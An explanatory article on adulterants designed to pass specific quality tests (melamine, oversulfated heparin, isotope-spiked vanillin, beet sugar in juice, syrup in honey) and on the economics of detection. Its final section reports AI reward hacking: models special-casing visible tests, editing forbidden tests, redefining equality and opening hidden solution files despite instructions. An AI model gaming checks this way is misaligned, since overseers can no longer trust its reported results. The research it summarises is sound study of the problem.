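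The EU has introduced a list of approved exporters. If inspectors find that an exporter has broken the honey rules, its later shipments face compulsory checks until ten in a row pass. This works well if the test is good. If the test catches adulterated honey 80% of the time, a cheating exporter has almost no chance of passing ten in a row. If the syrup is so well made that the test catches it only 10% of the time, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The exporter can then return to ordinary checks while still selling the same syrup.

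## Which other products have been designed around a specific test?

Similar cases have occurred with heparin, vanillin and orange juice. In 2007 and 2008, heparin, a blood-thinning drug, passed its clotting test despite containing a chemically modified carbohydrate, and patients died. In the 1980s, someone added carbon-13 to synthetic vanillin so that it would pass an isotope test for natural vanilla. Around the same time, sellers of adulterated orange juice switched to beet sugar, which does not show up in the isotope test for maize and cane sugar. The evidence that someone designed the product around the test is strongest for vanillin, nearly as strong for heparin and weaker for juice.

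### Heparin and the clotting test

Doctors give heparin, which manufacturers extract mostly from pig intestines, to stop blood from clotting, for example during dialysis. It consists of long sugar chains that carry sulfate groups, and their structure differs even between animals of the same species. No laboratory can read the full sequence of a chain. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019) explains that regulators therefore judged heparin mainly by its effect. A batch was acceptable if it slowed clotting as much as a reference sample did. Regulators assumed that any impurity would lower the measured effect.

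Late in 2007, some American patients began to react badly within half an hour of receiving heparin. Their blood pressure fell, and many felt sick or short of breath. Chemists at several laboratories examined suspect batches by NMR and other methods and found oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS). Ordinary chondroitin sulfate, a common arthritis supplement, has about one sulfate group on each pair of sugar units. OSCS has four and does not occur in nature. Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), quoted by BioPharm International, said it mimicked heparin's activity and so looked like heparin in standard tests.

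Hogwood, Naggi and colleagues measured how well OSCS imitated heparin by purifying it from contaminated heparin and comparing it with genuine heparin in several tests (*The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate*, 2018). The sheep plasma test is a modified version of the official European method of the time. The results are in international units of activity per milligram.

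| Test | Heparin | OSCS | Ordinary chondroitin sulfate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clotting time of sheep plasma | 226 | 181 | Below 1 |
| Clotting time of human plasma | 209 | 56 | Below 1 |
| Blocking of factor Xa through antithrombin | 214 | 5.7 | Below 1 |
| Blocking of thrombin through antithrombin | 209 | 4.9 | Below 1 |

Heparin works mainly by strengthening antithrombin, a blood protein that blocks two clotting enzymes, thrombin and factor Xa. OSCS hardly binds to antithrombin and acts instead through another protein, heparin cofactor II. A clotting test measures only how long the plasma takes to clot, so it can't distinguish between the two mechanisms.

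OSCS also passed a safeguard built into the test, in which the analyst tries several dilutions and checks that the sample's effect changes with the dose in the same way as the standard's. Hogwood and colleagues say that substances which work as differently from heparin as OSCS does usually fail this check.

One contaminated sample was 19.3% OSCS by weight. If the activities simply add up, the sheep plasma test would give

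0.807 × 226 + 0.193 × 181 = 217 units,

only 4% less than pure heparin. The factor Xa test would give 174 units instead of 214, a drop of 19%, which is almost exactly the share of OSCS. The same amount of ordinary chondroitin sulfate would have lowered the sheep plasma reading by 19% too. The added sulfate groups are what hid the dilution.

### What OSCS did to patients

*Contaminated heparin associated with adverse clinical events* (Kishimoto and colleagues, 2008) reports blind tests of suspect and control batches to find out whether OSCS caused the reactions. According to The Hospitalist, the FDA supplied 29 batches, 13 of them linked to reactions. In human plasma, heparin containing OSCS activated an enzyme called kallikrein, while the same doses of clean heparin did not. Kallikrein releases bradykinin, which widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. In rats and pigs, OSCS caused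 a sharp fall in blood pressure, and a drug that blocks bradykinin prevented it. Medical records also linked OSCS to the reactions. Where investigators knew which batch a patient had received, 52 of 54 reactions followed heparin containing OSCS.

Sources differ on how many people died. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions, while Devlin and colleagues give more than 100 deaths in North America alone. *Heparin Mimetics* gives 246 recorded deaths among patients receiving heparin during the period, though OSCS may not have caused all of them. In *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014) think millions of Americans likely received contaminated heparin. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* notes that only hundreds of reports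 followed, so most of these patients probably had no reaction.

The fourth sulfate group on each pair of sugars made OSCS much more dangerous but did little to help it pass the clotting test. Hogwood and colleagues made versions with different amounts of sulfate and tested them in sheep plasma. Those with about three sulfate groups per pair of sugars scored 129 to 141 units, and those with four scored 137 to 142. But it took roughly four to ten times as much of the three-sulfate versions to activate the same amount of kallikrein. A less dangerous adulterant would have passed almost as easily, but its maker had no reason to choose one just to pass the clotting test.

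### What replaced the clotting test

In 2008 the US Pharmacopeia began requiring manufacturers to run two tests of heparin's identity before testing its strength. One was NMR, in which analysts look for 16 characteristic peaks. The other was capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by how they move in an electric field. Electrophoresis was later replaced by chromatography that separates molecules by charge and can detect as little as 0.02% to 0.1% OSCS. The Pharmacopeia also replaced the clotting test with the two antithrombin tests in the table. These are much harder to pass with OSCS, but they can't replace the identity tests, because a batch that reads 19% low might just be weak heparin.

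Another new rule limits the lengths of the chains. Devlin and colleagues say that part of it is meant to stop manufacturers from blending failed batches into good ones. They warn that laboratories chose most of the new methods to find OSCS, so a different contaminant might still get through. They suggest comparing each batch's spectrum with a library of genuine heparins, much as laboratories do with honey.

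### Vanillin with the right average

Vanillin is the main flavour compound in vanilla. Making the same molecule from petroleum or wood is far cheaper than extracting it from vanilla pods. Laboratories therefore began using carbon isotopes to identify its source. The vanilla orchid uses a third type of photosynthesis, called CAM, which gives its tissues a δ13C of around −21‰. Vanillin from petroleum or C3 plants contains less carbon-13, according to *Isotopic characterization of vanillin ex glucose by GC-IRMS*.

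A seller can close this gap by mixing in a little vanillin made with extra carbon-13. Suppose the synthetic vanillin is at −30‰ and has to reach −21‰. The molecule has eight carbon atoms, six in a ring, one in a methyl group and one in a carbonyl group. The easiest way is to put all the extra carbon-13 in one position, such as the methyl group. That single atom then has to make up the difference for all eight, so its value must rise by 8 × 9 = 72‰, from −30‰ to +42‰. The average is now correct:

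(7 × (−30) + 42) / 8 = −21‰.

This takes only about 0.8 grams of vanillin with a pure carbon-13 methyl group per kilogram. But no plant could have produced the result, because its methyl group is at +42‰, far above the value of about −8‰ for carbon dioxide in the air. The ring and the carbonyl group are still at −30‰, too low for vanilla.

In the 1980s the chemists Krueger and Krueger exposed this kind of fraud by measuring the methyl carbon separately. They then developed a similar test for vanillin with the extra carbon-13 in its carbonyl group. Dividing the carbon-13 between the two positions wouldn't have helped the fraudsters much, because each position would still have been at +6‰.

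An average sets only one condition on eight numbers, so countless combinations satisfy it. Measuring two positions separately adds two more conditions. To pass every possible test of this kind, a forger would have to know and reproduce the natural values at all eight positions, including the six in the ring. This would require several specially made ingredients instead of one.

Krueger Food Laboratories' *Analytical Services For The Food Industry* lists separate tests for vanillin's methyl and carbonyl carbons, as well as tests of its hydrogen isotopes and radiocarbon. Petroleum contains no radiocarbon because the radiocarbon decayed long ago. Chemists are still improving the measurements. *Comparison of carbon isotope ratio measurement of the vanillin methoxy group* (Greule, Le and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of measuring the isotope ratio of the methyl carbon.

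Vanillin made from glucose, a newer product, can pass the old test without any added carbon-13. Its average carbon-13 level can fall within the range for vanilla pods or even above it, so *Isotopic characterization* also measured individual positions in the molecule and hydrogen isotopes. This vanillin may fool a laboratory that checks only the average, but that doesn't mean anyone developed it to do so.

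### Beet sugar in orange juice

Orange trees are C3 plants, so the carbon isotope test detects cane and maize syrup in orange juice as it does in honey. Doner, Ajie and colleagues (1987), in *Detecting Sugar Beet Syrups in Orange Juice*, say that enforcement with the carbon test had largely discouraged sellers from adding these syrups. Syrup from sugar beet, which is also a C3 plant, had become the main adulterant in American orange juice, a market worth about $2 billion a year.

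Beet sugar is almost pure sucrose, while orange juice also contains glucose and fructose. According to Technology Networks' *Analysis of Fruit Juice Adulterated with Medium Invert Sugar from Beets*, splitting about half of the sucrose gives glucose, fructose and sucrose in a ratio of 1:1:2, close to the ratio in orange juice. Juice with this mixture added would then pass a simple test of its sugars.

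In 1984, chemists published a test that used the water instead. The water in orange juice contains more of the heavy isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen than the water in beet syrup. But factories that make orange concentrate boil off water, and the water from the fourth stage is rich in both isotopes. A seller could add it to the juice along with the syrup. Doner and colleagues say the availability of this water had made the test ineffective.

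Researchers responded by measuring the isotopes in the sucrose itself. Some of the hydrogen atoms in sucrose swap places with those in water, so they first removed these chemically. The amount of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the remaining hydrogen depends on where the plant grew, because groundwater in orange-growing regions contains more deuterium than groundwater where most sugar beet grows. On a scale like the one for carbon-13, sucrose from 14 orange juices averaged −27‰ and 13 beet sugars averaged −143‰, with no overlap between the two ranges.

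They combined the hydrogen and oxygen values into a limit that should wrongly reject only one pure juice in 10,000. They extrapolated that rate from 14 juices. Because the limit is so cautious, an average orange juice could, by their formula, get about 30% of its sucrose from average beet sugar and still pass.

The test also examines only sucrose, so a seller who splits nearly all the beet sugar into glucose and fructose leaves little beet sucrose to detect. Replacing a fifth of the juice's sugar with this syrup would change the ratio of glucose, fructose and sucrose from 1:1:2 to 3:3:4. Even this change might escape notice, because GAO's *Fruit Juice Adulteration* (1995), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says that testing the balance of sugars works only when added sugar is about 20% to 25% or more.

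GAO calls beet sugar the hardest juice adulterant to detect. In 1995, a carbon isotope test for cane or maize sugar cost $50, while the NMR test for beet sugar cost $450 to $700. The most sophisticated version of the NMR test was not available in the United States. Experts told GAO that a laboratory needed a set of tests to verify a juice.

Adulteration seems to have been more common where buyers tested less. Florida's citrus department found it in 18% of 120 juice samples meant for schools and other institutions, but in about 1% of 2,503 samples taken mainly from the retail market. The department did not choose the samples at random, so these are not reliable estimates for the whole market. Few schools could have afforded the department's tests. GAO calculated that testing one sample every three months would have cost a small school district 84% of what it spent on juice.

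The following table compares heparin, vanillin and orange juice.

| | Heparin | Vanillin | Orange juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality wanted | Genuine heparin | Vanillin from vanilla pods | Pure juice |
| Thing measured | Slower clotting | Average δ13C | δ13C, then isotopes in the water |
| Adulterant | OSCS | Synthetic vanillin with added carbon-13 | Beet sugar |
| What exposed it | Patients' reactions, then NMR and electrophoresis | δ13C of the methyl and carbonyl carbons | Isotopes in the sucrose |
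| What replaced the test | Identity tests and antithrombin tests | Tests of separate positions | A set of several tests |
| Evidence of design | Strong inference | Near proof from the product itself | Inference, mainly from timing |

### Proof and inference

In the milk scandal, according to the police, Geng bought melamine after he heard that it raised the protein reading. There is no comparable account of anyone's motives for vanillin, but the product itself is almost as strong evidence of intent. Carbon-13 costs money and doesn't improve the taste, so the only reason to add it to a flavouring is to change the result of an isotope test.

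Establishing intent in the heparin case requires more inference. *FDA pinpoints contaminant in Baxter's heparin* (Richwine, 2008) reported that the FDA had identified OSCS but did not yet know whether someone had added it on purpose. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* later examined raw and finished heparin and concluded that someone had added the contaminants intentionally at an early stage of production. Chemical analysis is better at showing when a substance entered the process than why. But ordinary chondroitin sulfate would have failed the clotting test, and somebody carried out an extra chemical step that made it pass. The contaminant also made up almost a fifth of a sample, which makes an accident very hard to believe.

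The proportions of natural compounds called sterols can reveal seed oil blended into olive oil. *The Detection of Adulteration with Desterolized Oils* (Grob, 1994) reports that producers remove sterols from seed oils to make the oils undetectable. The process leaves breakdown products, which laboratories now measure with the International Olive Council's *Determination of Sterenes in Refined Vegetable Oils* (2017). Ordinary refining also produces some of them, so laboratories have to examine their proportions as well as their presence.

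Courts have proved fraud in the juice trade, but not necessarily that anyone designed a product to pass a particular test. GAO counted six successful federal prosecutions since the mid-1980s, over frauds worth about $2 million to $37 million each. One company rebuilt part of its plant to hide the pipes that carried beet sugar into orange juice, and government inspectors missed them. The hidden pipes prove that the company wanted to deceive inspectors, but it may have chosen beet sugar only because it was cheap.

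In the best-known juice case, the adulterant didn't have to be sophisticated. Beech-Nut sold apple juice made from a suspiciously cheap concentrate. In 1979 outside laboratories found that some batches were mostly corn syrup, according to the Department of Justice's *John F. Lavery, Petitioner v. United States of America* (1989). Lavery, the vice-president for operations, kept buying from the same supplier and told the head of research to make further testing a low priority. Prosecutors alleged that the supplier also used beet sugar, but the isotope test can't have been the main obstacle, because Beech-Nut was ignoring its own test results.

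Using water from concentrate factories would be better evidence that a product was designed around the test, since an ordinary cheat would use tap water. But Doner and colleagues report only that sellers could obtain this water, and do not describe anyone caught using it.

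## What makes a test costly to cheat?

Cheating is profitable when faking the measured property costs less than supplying the real quality, even after adding the expected penalty. A test can deter cheating by making a convincing fake more expensive or by making detection more likely. The prices of honey and rice syrup give a rough idea of how often inspectors would have to catch adulterated honey to make selling it unprofitable.

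### How often would inspectors have to catch adulterated honey?

At the prices from Ždiniaková and colleagues used earlier, €2.32 a kilogram for honey and €0.50 for rice syrup, replacing half the honey saves the seller €0.91. Suppose that the authorities confiscate a consignment they catch but impose no other penalty. The seller then loses €2.32 a kilogram, and the fraud stops paying when

probability of detection × 2.32 > 0.91,

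or when the probability is above 39%. The following table repeats the calculation for other prices and mixtures, with syrup always at €0.50.

| Price of honey per kg | Share of syrup | Saving per kg | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2.32 | 20% | €0.36 | 16% |
| €2.32 | 50% | €0.91 | 39% |
| €2.32 | 80% | €1.46 | 63% |
| €1.40 | 50% | €0.45 | 32% |
| €3.50 | 50% | €1.50 | 43% |

The share of syrup matters much more than the price of honey. The two other honey prices come from *European Honey Market* (Bruneau, Adolphe and colleagues, 2024), a study by beekeeping organisations. It gives €3.50 as the typical price of honey traded within the EU and €1.40 as a low price that it associates with fraud. Its ten-year average for imports, €2.26, is close to the figure used here. The €1.40 price is almost exactly what the half-and-half mixture costs to make (€1.41). This is suspicious but doesn't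 prove fraud, because some beekeepers may produce honey for much less than the average.

The calculation assumes the seller cares only about average profit, pays the average price for genuine honey and has no other costs. A fine or the loss of future customers would lower the required detection rate. If the seller could resell a rejected consignment elsewhere for half its value, the required rate would rise to 78%.

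Actual detection rates are probably far below 39%. During the 2021–22 survey, authorities sampled about 15% of the consignments presented to import controls. If the tests caught 80% of the adulterated consignments sampled, and the authorities confiscated every one caught, a cheat would have had a 12% chance of losing a consignment. At that rate, the loss needed to deter the half-and-half mixture would be €7.58 a kilogram, or about €152,000 for a 20-tonne container of honey worth €46,400.

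That survey was a special campaign. In February 2026 the European Commission told beekeepers that checks at border posts depend mainly on risks to human and animal health. Syrup in honey rarely creates such a risk, so honey gets low priority under this system. The Commission added that detecting fraud is also an important aim and that it may adjust the rules for vulnerable products.

Melamine would have been easier to deter. In the earlier example, a collector who added 190 kilograms of water to a tonne of milk gained about 178 yuan after paying for the melamine, and risked losing milk worth about 1,190 yuan. A chance of detection above 15% would have made this unprofitable, but in 2008 the usual tests had almost no chance of finding melamine.

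### Paying only for what the buyer can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study how to pay someone when only part of the job is measurable. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but may have no good way to measure the builder's attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without careful work, and effort spent on speed leaves less for care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract then pays a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, because a bonus would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed.

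This result depends on the builder being willing to do some work without a bonus and having no preference about how to divide it between speed and care. It also covers only contracts in which pay changes linearly with the measured outcome.

In less extreme cases, some reward for the measured work is worthwhile. If the measurement is perfectly accurate, the best reward is

value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × amount displaced).

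For example, suppose an extra hour of measured or unmeasured work is worth €20 to the employer, and each extra hour of measured work displaces half an hour of unmeasured work. The best reward for measured work is then 20 − (20 × 0.5) = €10 an hour. If doing one kind of work makes the other easier, the reward should be higher than €20.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention outright faking. A teacher in South Carolina was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. They say that if faking uses up time or money, the best reward balances that waste against the real work the reward encourages.

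A dairy that pays a smaller bonus for a high protein reading gives its suppliers less reason to add melamine. But paying a flat price per litre wouldn't solve the problem, because that rewards adding water. The model also assumes that people do some good work without a bonus, which fits an employee better than a milk trader. It predicts that firms will employ people directly when important parts of their work are hard to measure. This resembles the Beijing dairy Sanyuan's costlier practice of relying mainly on farms it at least partly owned.

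### Designing a test that people will try to fake

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) model a regulator who announces a test and a producer who can secretly fake the property it measures. One of their examples is the "defeat device", software that makes a car run cleaner during an emissions test than on the road. They assume that faking costs more the further the faked value is from the true one. That cost can include expected fines and damage to the producer's reputation.

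If faking is free, no test provides any information, because a bad product can get the same result as a good one. If faking is expensive enough, the regulator can separate good products from bad by setting the pass mark above the real minimum. The gap has to be large enough that a producer just below the minimum would have to spend as much on faking as approval is worth. Good products between the minimum and the pass mark still pass, but only because their producers fake the difference.

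When faking is moderately expensive, even the highest possible pass mark does not deter everyone. The regulator does best by approving some bad products at random, so that their producers have less to gain from faking. When faking is cheaper, the regulator also has to reject some good products.

Melamine was so cheap that a higher pass mark would have been useless. At the price Fang gave, raising the protein reading of a tonne of milk by 0.1 percentage points cost less than 3 yuan, while the milk sold for about 1,000 yuan. For faking to cost as much as the milk sold for, the pass mark would have had to be about 35 percentage points above the real minimum, but milk contains only about 3% protein.

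The solution for cases where faking is expensive also works poorly for food, because it relies on producers of good milk doctoring it slightly. The test would wrongly reject milk from farmers who refused.

Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a regulator who can detect faking. Detection helps most when faking is cheap, and it is the only way to get useful information when faking is free. A melamine test detects faking in milk by identifying the chemical added to raise the nitrogen reading.

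### Many small suppliers and one tank

In *Economically Motivated Adulteration in Farming Supply Chains*, Levi, Singhvi and Zheng model a manufacturer that buys milk from many similar farms and pays more for better quality. It stores samples from some farms, mixes all the milk and sometimes tests the mixture. If the test finds an adulterant, the manufacturer tests the stored samples and punishes the farms responsible.

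Suppose the manufacturer tests half the time, pays 15% extra for good milk and charges a penalty equal to the full price of the farm's milk. If its test is perfect but it stores samples from only 4% of farms, the expected penalty is about 2.3% of the price of poor milk. A farm then gains from adulterating whenever more than about 15% of its milk is poor. If the manufacturer stores samples from 89% of farms, the expected penalty is over three times the most a farm could gain from adulterating.

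An imperfect test changes which farms cheat. In this version of the model, the chance of detection rises with the share of adulterated milk in the mixture. A farm with only a little poor milk can hide it among everyone else's good milk. Testing the mixture more often has little effect when there are thousands of farms, because each farm's milk barely changes the chance of detection.

Better cows can then lead to more fraud, because a farm that expects its neighbours' milk to be good feels safer adulterating its own. Levi and colleagues think this may have happened in China, where dairies invested in quality after 2008 but farms began adding another toxic protein booster in 2011. This is only one case, and the timing alone doesn't show that better milk encouraged the fraud.

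Levi and colleagues also applied the model to two Chinese dairies. The predicted average probability that a farm would adulterate its milk was 0.617 for Sanlu, which had 52,000 small suppliers, and 0.003 for Bright Dairy, which had 2,335 larger ones. The prediction fits Sanlu's heavy contamination. But they assumed that Bright had better milk, tested more often and stored samples from a larger share of its farms, so the number of suppliers doesn't explain the whole difference.

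More accurate tests can also encourage those who still cheat to use larger doses. If farms add an illegal drug to prevent disease, a perfect test detects a small dose as easily as a large one, so a farm that still cheats might as well use the maximum. Honey tests that only show whether a marker is present create a similar incentive. With a 12% chance of detection, mixtures containing up to about 15% syrup lose money on average, while those with more syrup make money. A seller who is going to cheat therefore does better by adding a lot of syrup, unless a higher dose makes detection more likely.

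### Measuring something closer to the quality

A test of true protein makes faking more expensive because adding melamine no longer raises the result. Melamine provided a kilogram of apparent protein for about 2.8 yuan. The same amount of protein in milk cost about 32 yuan, if we attribute the milk's whole price to its protein.

A seller could still pass a true-protein test by adding a cheap plant protein. At an invented price of 16 yuan a kilogram, replacing the missing protein in the watered milk would cost about 67 yuan, compared with 12 yuan for melamine. The seller's gain would fall from 178 to 123 yuan per tonne of original milk, so the fraud would still be profitable. Customers would at least be drinking protein, although not milk protein, and people with soy allergies could be at risk if it came from soy. The test also requires an extra laboratory step, which adds time and expense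 for every sample.

### Why three tests may be no better than one

Suppose a laboratory has three tests that each catch 60% of adulterated honey. If the tests fail independently, an adulterated sample has a 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% chance of passing all three, so together they catch about 94%. The following table shows how much this rate falls if the same syrups pass every test, and what share of consignments authorities would have to test to reach the 39% detection rate.

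| How the tests fail | Caught by at least one | Consignments to test |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 94% | 42% |
| All three miss the same 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Someone designed the syrup to pass all three | 0% | No number is enough |

Ždiniaková and colleagues describe syrups as "tailor-made" to imitate the sugar profile of genuine honey. Measurements on older syrups can't rule out a syrup that passes the tests. The tests may still catch 94% of other sellers' adulterated honey, but a seller with such a syrup faces no risk from them.

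Adding a test helps most when passing it requires a separate and expensive change to the syrup. A second test for leftovers from starch processing may add little protection, since one purification step could remove what both tests detect. An isotope test requires a separate change, because the seller has to use syrup from the right kind of plant as well as purify it.

But purification seems to be cheap. Ždiniaková and colleagues say that rice syrup costs €0.40 to €0.60 a kilogram, depending on purity. In a half-and-half mixture, using the purest syrup instead of the cheapest adds only €0.10 a kilogram and leaves a saving of €0.86. A syrup that passes every test may cost more, but if inspectors still caught 12% of consignments, its price would have to reach about €1.76 a kilogram before the mixture stopped being profitable.

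Combining tests also rejects more genuine honey. Three independent tests that each wrongly flag 3% of genuine samples together flag almost 9%. Requiring two positive results would reduce this to about 0.3%, but the tests would then catch only 65% of adulterated honey.

The cost of testing is a smaller obstacle for large shipments. Three tests at Fera's price would cost roughly €0.09 a kilogram for a 20-tonne container, about a tenth of what the half-and-half mixture saves. The juice industry is also moving towards combined testing. *New Analytical Methods Aim to Better Protect Fruit Juices from Adulteration* describes a project to replace single tests with a set of methods for four kinds of fruit.

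Levi and colleagues say that inspecting finished products can't reliably stop adulteration unless tests can find adulterants that nobody has identified. Non-targeted profiles such as NMR can do this in principle, but they also wrongly reject some unusual honeys, and the producers often can't check those rejections. In the EU survey, the JRC used a commercial NMR profile only as supporting evidence in some cases.

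### Should inspectors keep their tests secret?

Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that everyone knows the test in advance, so their results don't show what a regulator could gain from secrecy. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory has the same three tests but can afford only one per consignment, and a seller has a syrup that passes one of them. If the laboratory always uses that test, it never detects the syrup. If it chooses at random, it uses one of the other two tests two-thirds of the time, so the detection rate is 2/3 × 60% = 40%. That is just enough to deter the half-and-half mixture if the laboratory tests every consignment. Choosing at random doesn't help against a syrup that passes all three tests.

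A laboratory could also keep an entire method secret. This works only until commercial laboratories offer the method and sellers can use it to check their mixtures, as OLAF found some traders doing with other tests. Replacing the method regularly would make such checks less useful, but validating each new method on genuine honeys is slow and expensive.

Secrecy also makes false accusations harder to correct. An accused beekeeper can't ask another laboratory to repeat a secret test, and a court can't easily judge how often the test is wrong. The official methods that the Commission must adopt by June 2028 will be part of EU law, so syrup makers will be able to read them.

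Choosing at random among published methods seems a better compromise than keeping the methods secret. Authorities could publish every method and its error rates, and conceal only which one they will use on a particular consignment. They would tell the seller afterwards which one they had used, so an honest producer could challenge the result. Sellers could still prepare for the published tests, but they would need a syrup that passes all of them.

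### Sampling earlier and keeping the samples

Sampling milk before it reaches a shared tank makes cheats much easier to trace, but it matters less for detecting a known adulterant with a sensitive test. If one farm's milk contains 820 milligrams of melamine per kilogram, it would take an equal amount of clean milk from each of more than 300 other farms to dilute it to the international limit of 2.5 milligrams per kilogram. A laboratory could find melamine concentrations far below that limit, but it couldn't tell which farm was responsible without separate samples.

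Testing every small farm is expensive. Levi and colleagues note that a dairy can measure butterfat in about 10 minutes, while tests for adulterants may need a specialist laboratory and take weeks. The dairy often has to pay the farmer before the results arrive. Levi and colleagues also prove that keeping fraud below a given level always costs more when the same supply comes from more farms.

Early samples of honey also miss any syrup that a trader adds after the honey leaves the beekeeper. Inspectors can partly check for this by comparing how much honey a country sells with how much its bees could plausibly make. According to Bruneau and colleagues, China produced about 461,900 tonnes of honey in 2022, compared with 286,000 in the EU. China had about half as many colonies, so it produced roughly three times as much honey per colony. Better forage or different beekeeping could explain some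 of the difference, and Bruneau and colleagues doubt the reliability of the production data. But using a purer syrup would not make such figures more plausible.

If authorities keep samples, a seller has to worry about future tests as well as current ones. Suppose today's tests catch 10% of honey made with a new syrup, and a test developed within five years would catch half of the rest. If authorities retested every stored sample, the total chance of detection would be 10% + (90% × 50%) = 55%. If they retested only one in five, it would be 19%. Customers would have eaten the honey by then, so authorities would have to fine the seller instead of confiscating the honey, and the fine would work only if the company still existed and could pay.

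Levi and colleagues say that storing food samples is difficult and costly because food spoils and profit margins are small. Honey is easier to store than milk because it keeps for years without freezing. But repeated testing increases the risk of falsely accusing honest sellers. If authorities ran a new test on each sample every year for five years, and each test independently had a 3% chance of wrongly flagging genuine honey, about 14% of honest sellers would be falsely accused at least once. If authorities gave the seller a sealed part of the original sample, another laboratory could check the result.

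## Does AI trained against a checkable score produce the same kind of failure?

Yes, an AI system trained to raise a score can learn to do so without doing the task, much as melamine raised milk's nitrogen reading without adding protein. Researchers call this reward hacking. The score is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for the quality the developers want. In a 2026 experiment, three released models took a forbidden or questionable shortcut in between a third and a half of coding tasks when their instructions didn't warn against it. But some code that is unfit to use passes its tests without any cheating, because the tests measure only part of what makes code good.

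### How training on a proxy reward works

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text. Many then train it further by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning.

1. The model gets a task and writes several answers, which differ because it chooses words partly at random.
2. A checker scores each answer. It may be a set of software tests, a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or an AI judge with a list of criteria.
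3. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The process repeats over many tasks.

The checker's score is the only information about quality that reaches the model in step 3. If a real solution and a shortcut get the same score, training makes both more likely.

Suppose a model solves a hard task in 1% of its attempts, passes by a shortcut in 5% and fails in the rest. On an easy task, it finds a real solution in 50% of its attempts and takes the shortcut in 5%. If each round of training doubles the odds of a passing answer relative to a failing one, ten rounds have the following effect.

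| Share of answers | Hard task, before | Hard task, after | Easy task, before | Easy task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution | 1% | 16% | 50% | 91% |
| Shortcut | 5% | 82% | 5% | 9% |
| Failure | 94% | 2% | 45% | 0.1% |

The pass rate ends above 98% on both tasks, so someone who saw only the score would think the model had mastered both. Real solutions have also become more common on the hard task, but five out of six passing answers are still shortcuts. Actual training is more complicated, because a change that helps on one task also affects the model's answers to others.

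### Beating three visible tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that century years must divide by 400. The checker runs three tests, which the model can see: 2024 should give "true", while 2023 and 1900 should give "false". This program passes all three:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year == 2024
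```

Programmers call this special-casing, because the code handles the tested cases without implementing the general rule. A programmer making an honest but careless attempt at the rule might write a program that returns "true" for every year divisible by 4. It would fail the 1900 test, so a checker that rewards only a full pass would give it no credit. Yet between 2001 and 2400 this program gets 3 years wrong, while the special-cased one gets 96 wrong.

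A held-out test, which the model never sees, could expose the trick by using 2028 as an input. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea on a larger scale, with 30 programming tasks that range from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. All the coding agents (models that can edit files and run programs) scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their held-out scores were often much lower. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table that matched the test inputs to stored answers.

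The gap between visible and held-out scores was larger for bigger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. On tasks under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points, so the visible tests were a fairly good guide there. Stronger models had smaller gaps.

Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to cheat, warns that code can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without any cheating. A programmer may build each feature honestly and still fail to make the features work together. Such mistakes would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps. The lookup table is clearly a cheat, but the average gap includes both cheating and ordinary mistakes.

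### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests from existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written description of the task. One altered test requires a function that detects prime numbers to classify 7 as not prime. A program that follows the description must fail such a test, so any pass means that the model violated the description.

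OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks made from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, when one expected answer was wrong. It passed 54% when the tests also contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer, it passed 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that detected the test, counted how many times the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

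On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The loosest version asked it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that broke the specification was still obeying half of the request. Ambiguity can't explain all the cheating, because on the SWE-bench tasks stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving it a way to abandon the task and ask for human help lowered the rate to 9%.

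Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests. Cheating fell almost to zero, as we would expect when a model can't see which wrong answer would pass, but performance on the original, solvable tasks fell too. Making the tests readable but not editable restored that performance and stopped models from changing the tests, though models could still write code that special-cased them.

### How often do newer models take shortcuts?

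*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder containing the solution and the scoring tests to each of 89 programming tasks. Software recorded every time an agent opened those files, so nobody had to judge the agent's motives from its code. The following table shows how often three of the five models opened them.

| Instruction added to the task | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) |
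|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid solving the task in an unintended way | 15.9% | 25.0% | 59.8% |

The general warning roughly halved the rate for two of the models but not for Gemini. Even when the instructions explicitly banned reading the folder, Gemini opened the files in 16.3% of tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol never opened them. Agents took the shortcut more often on harder tasks, as in the example above.

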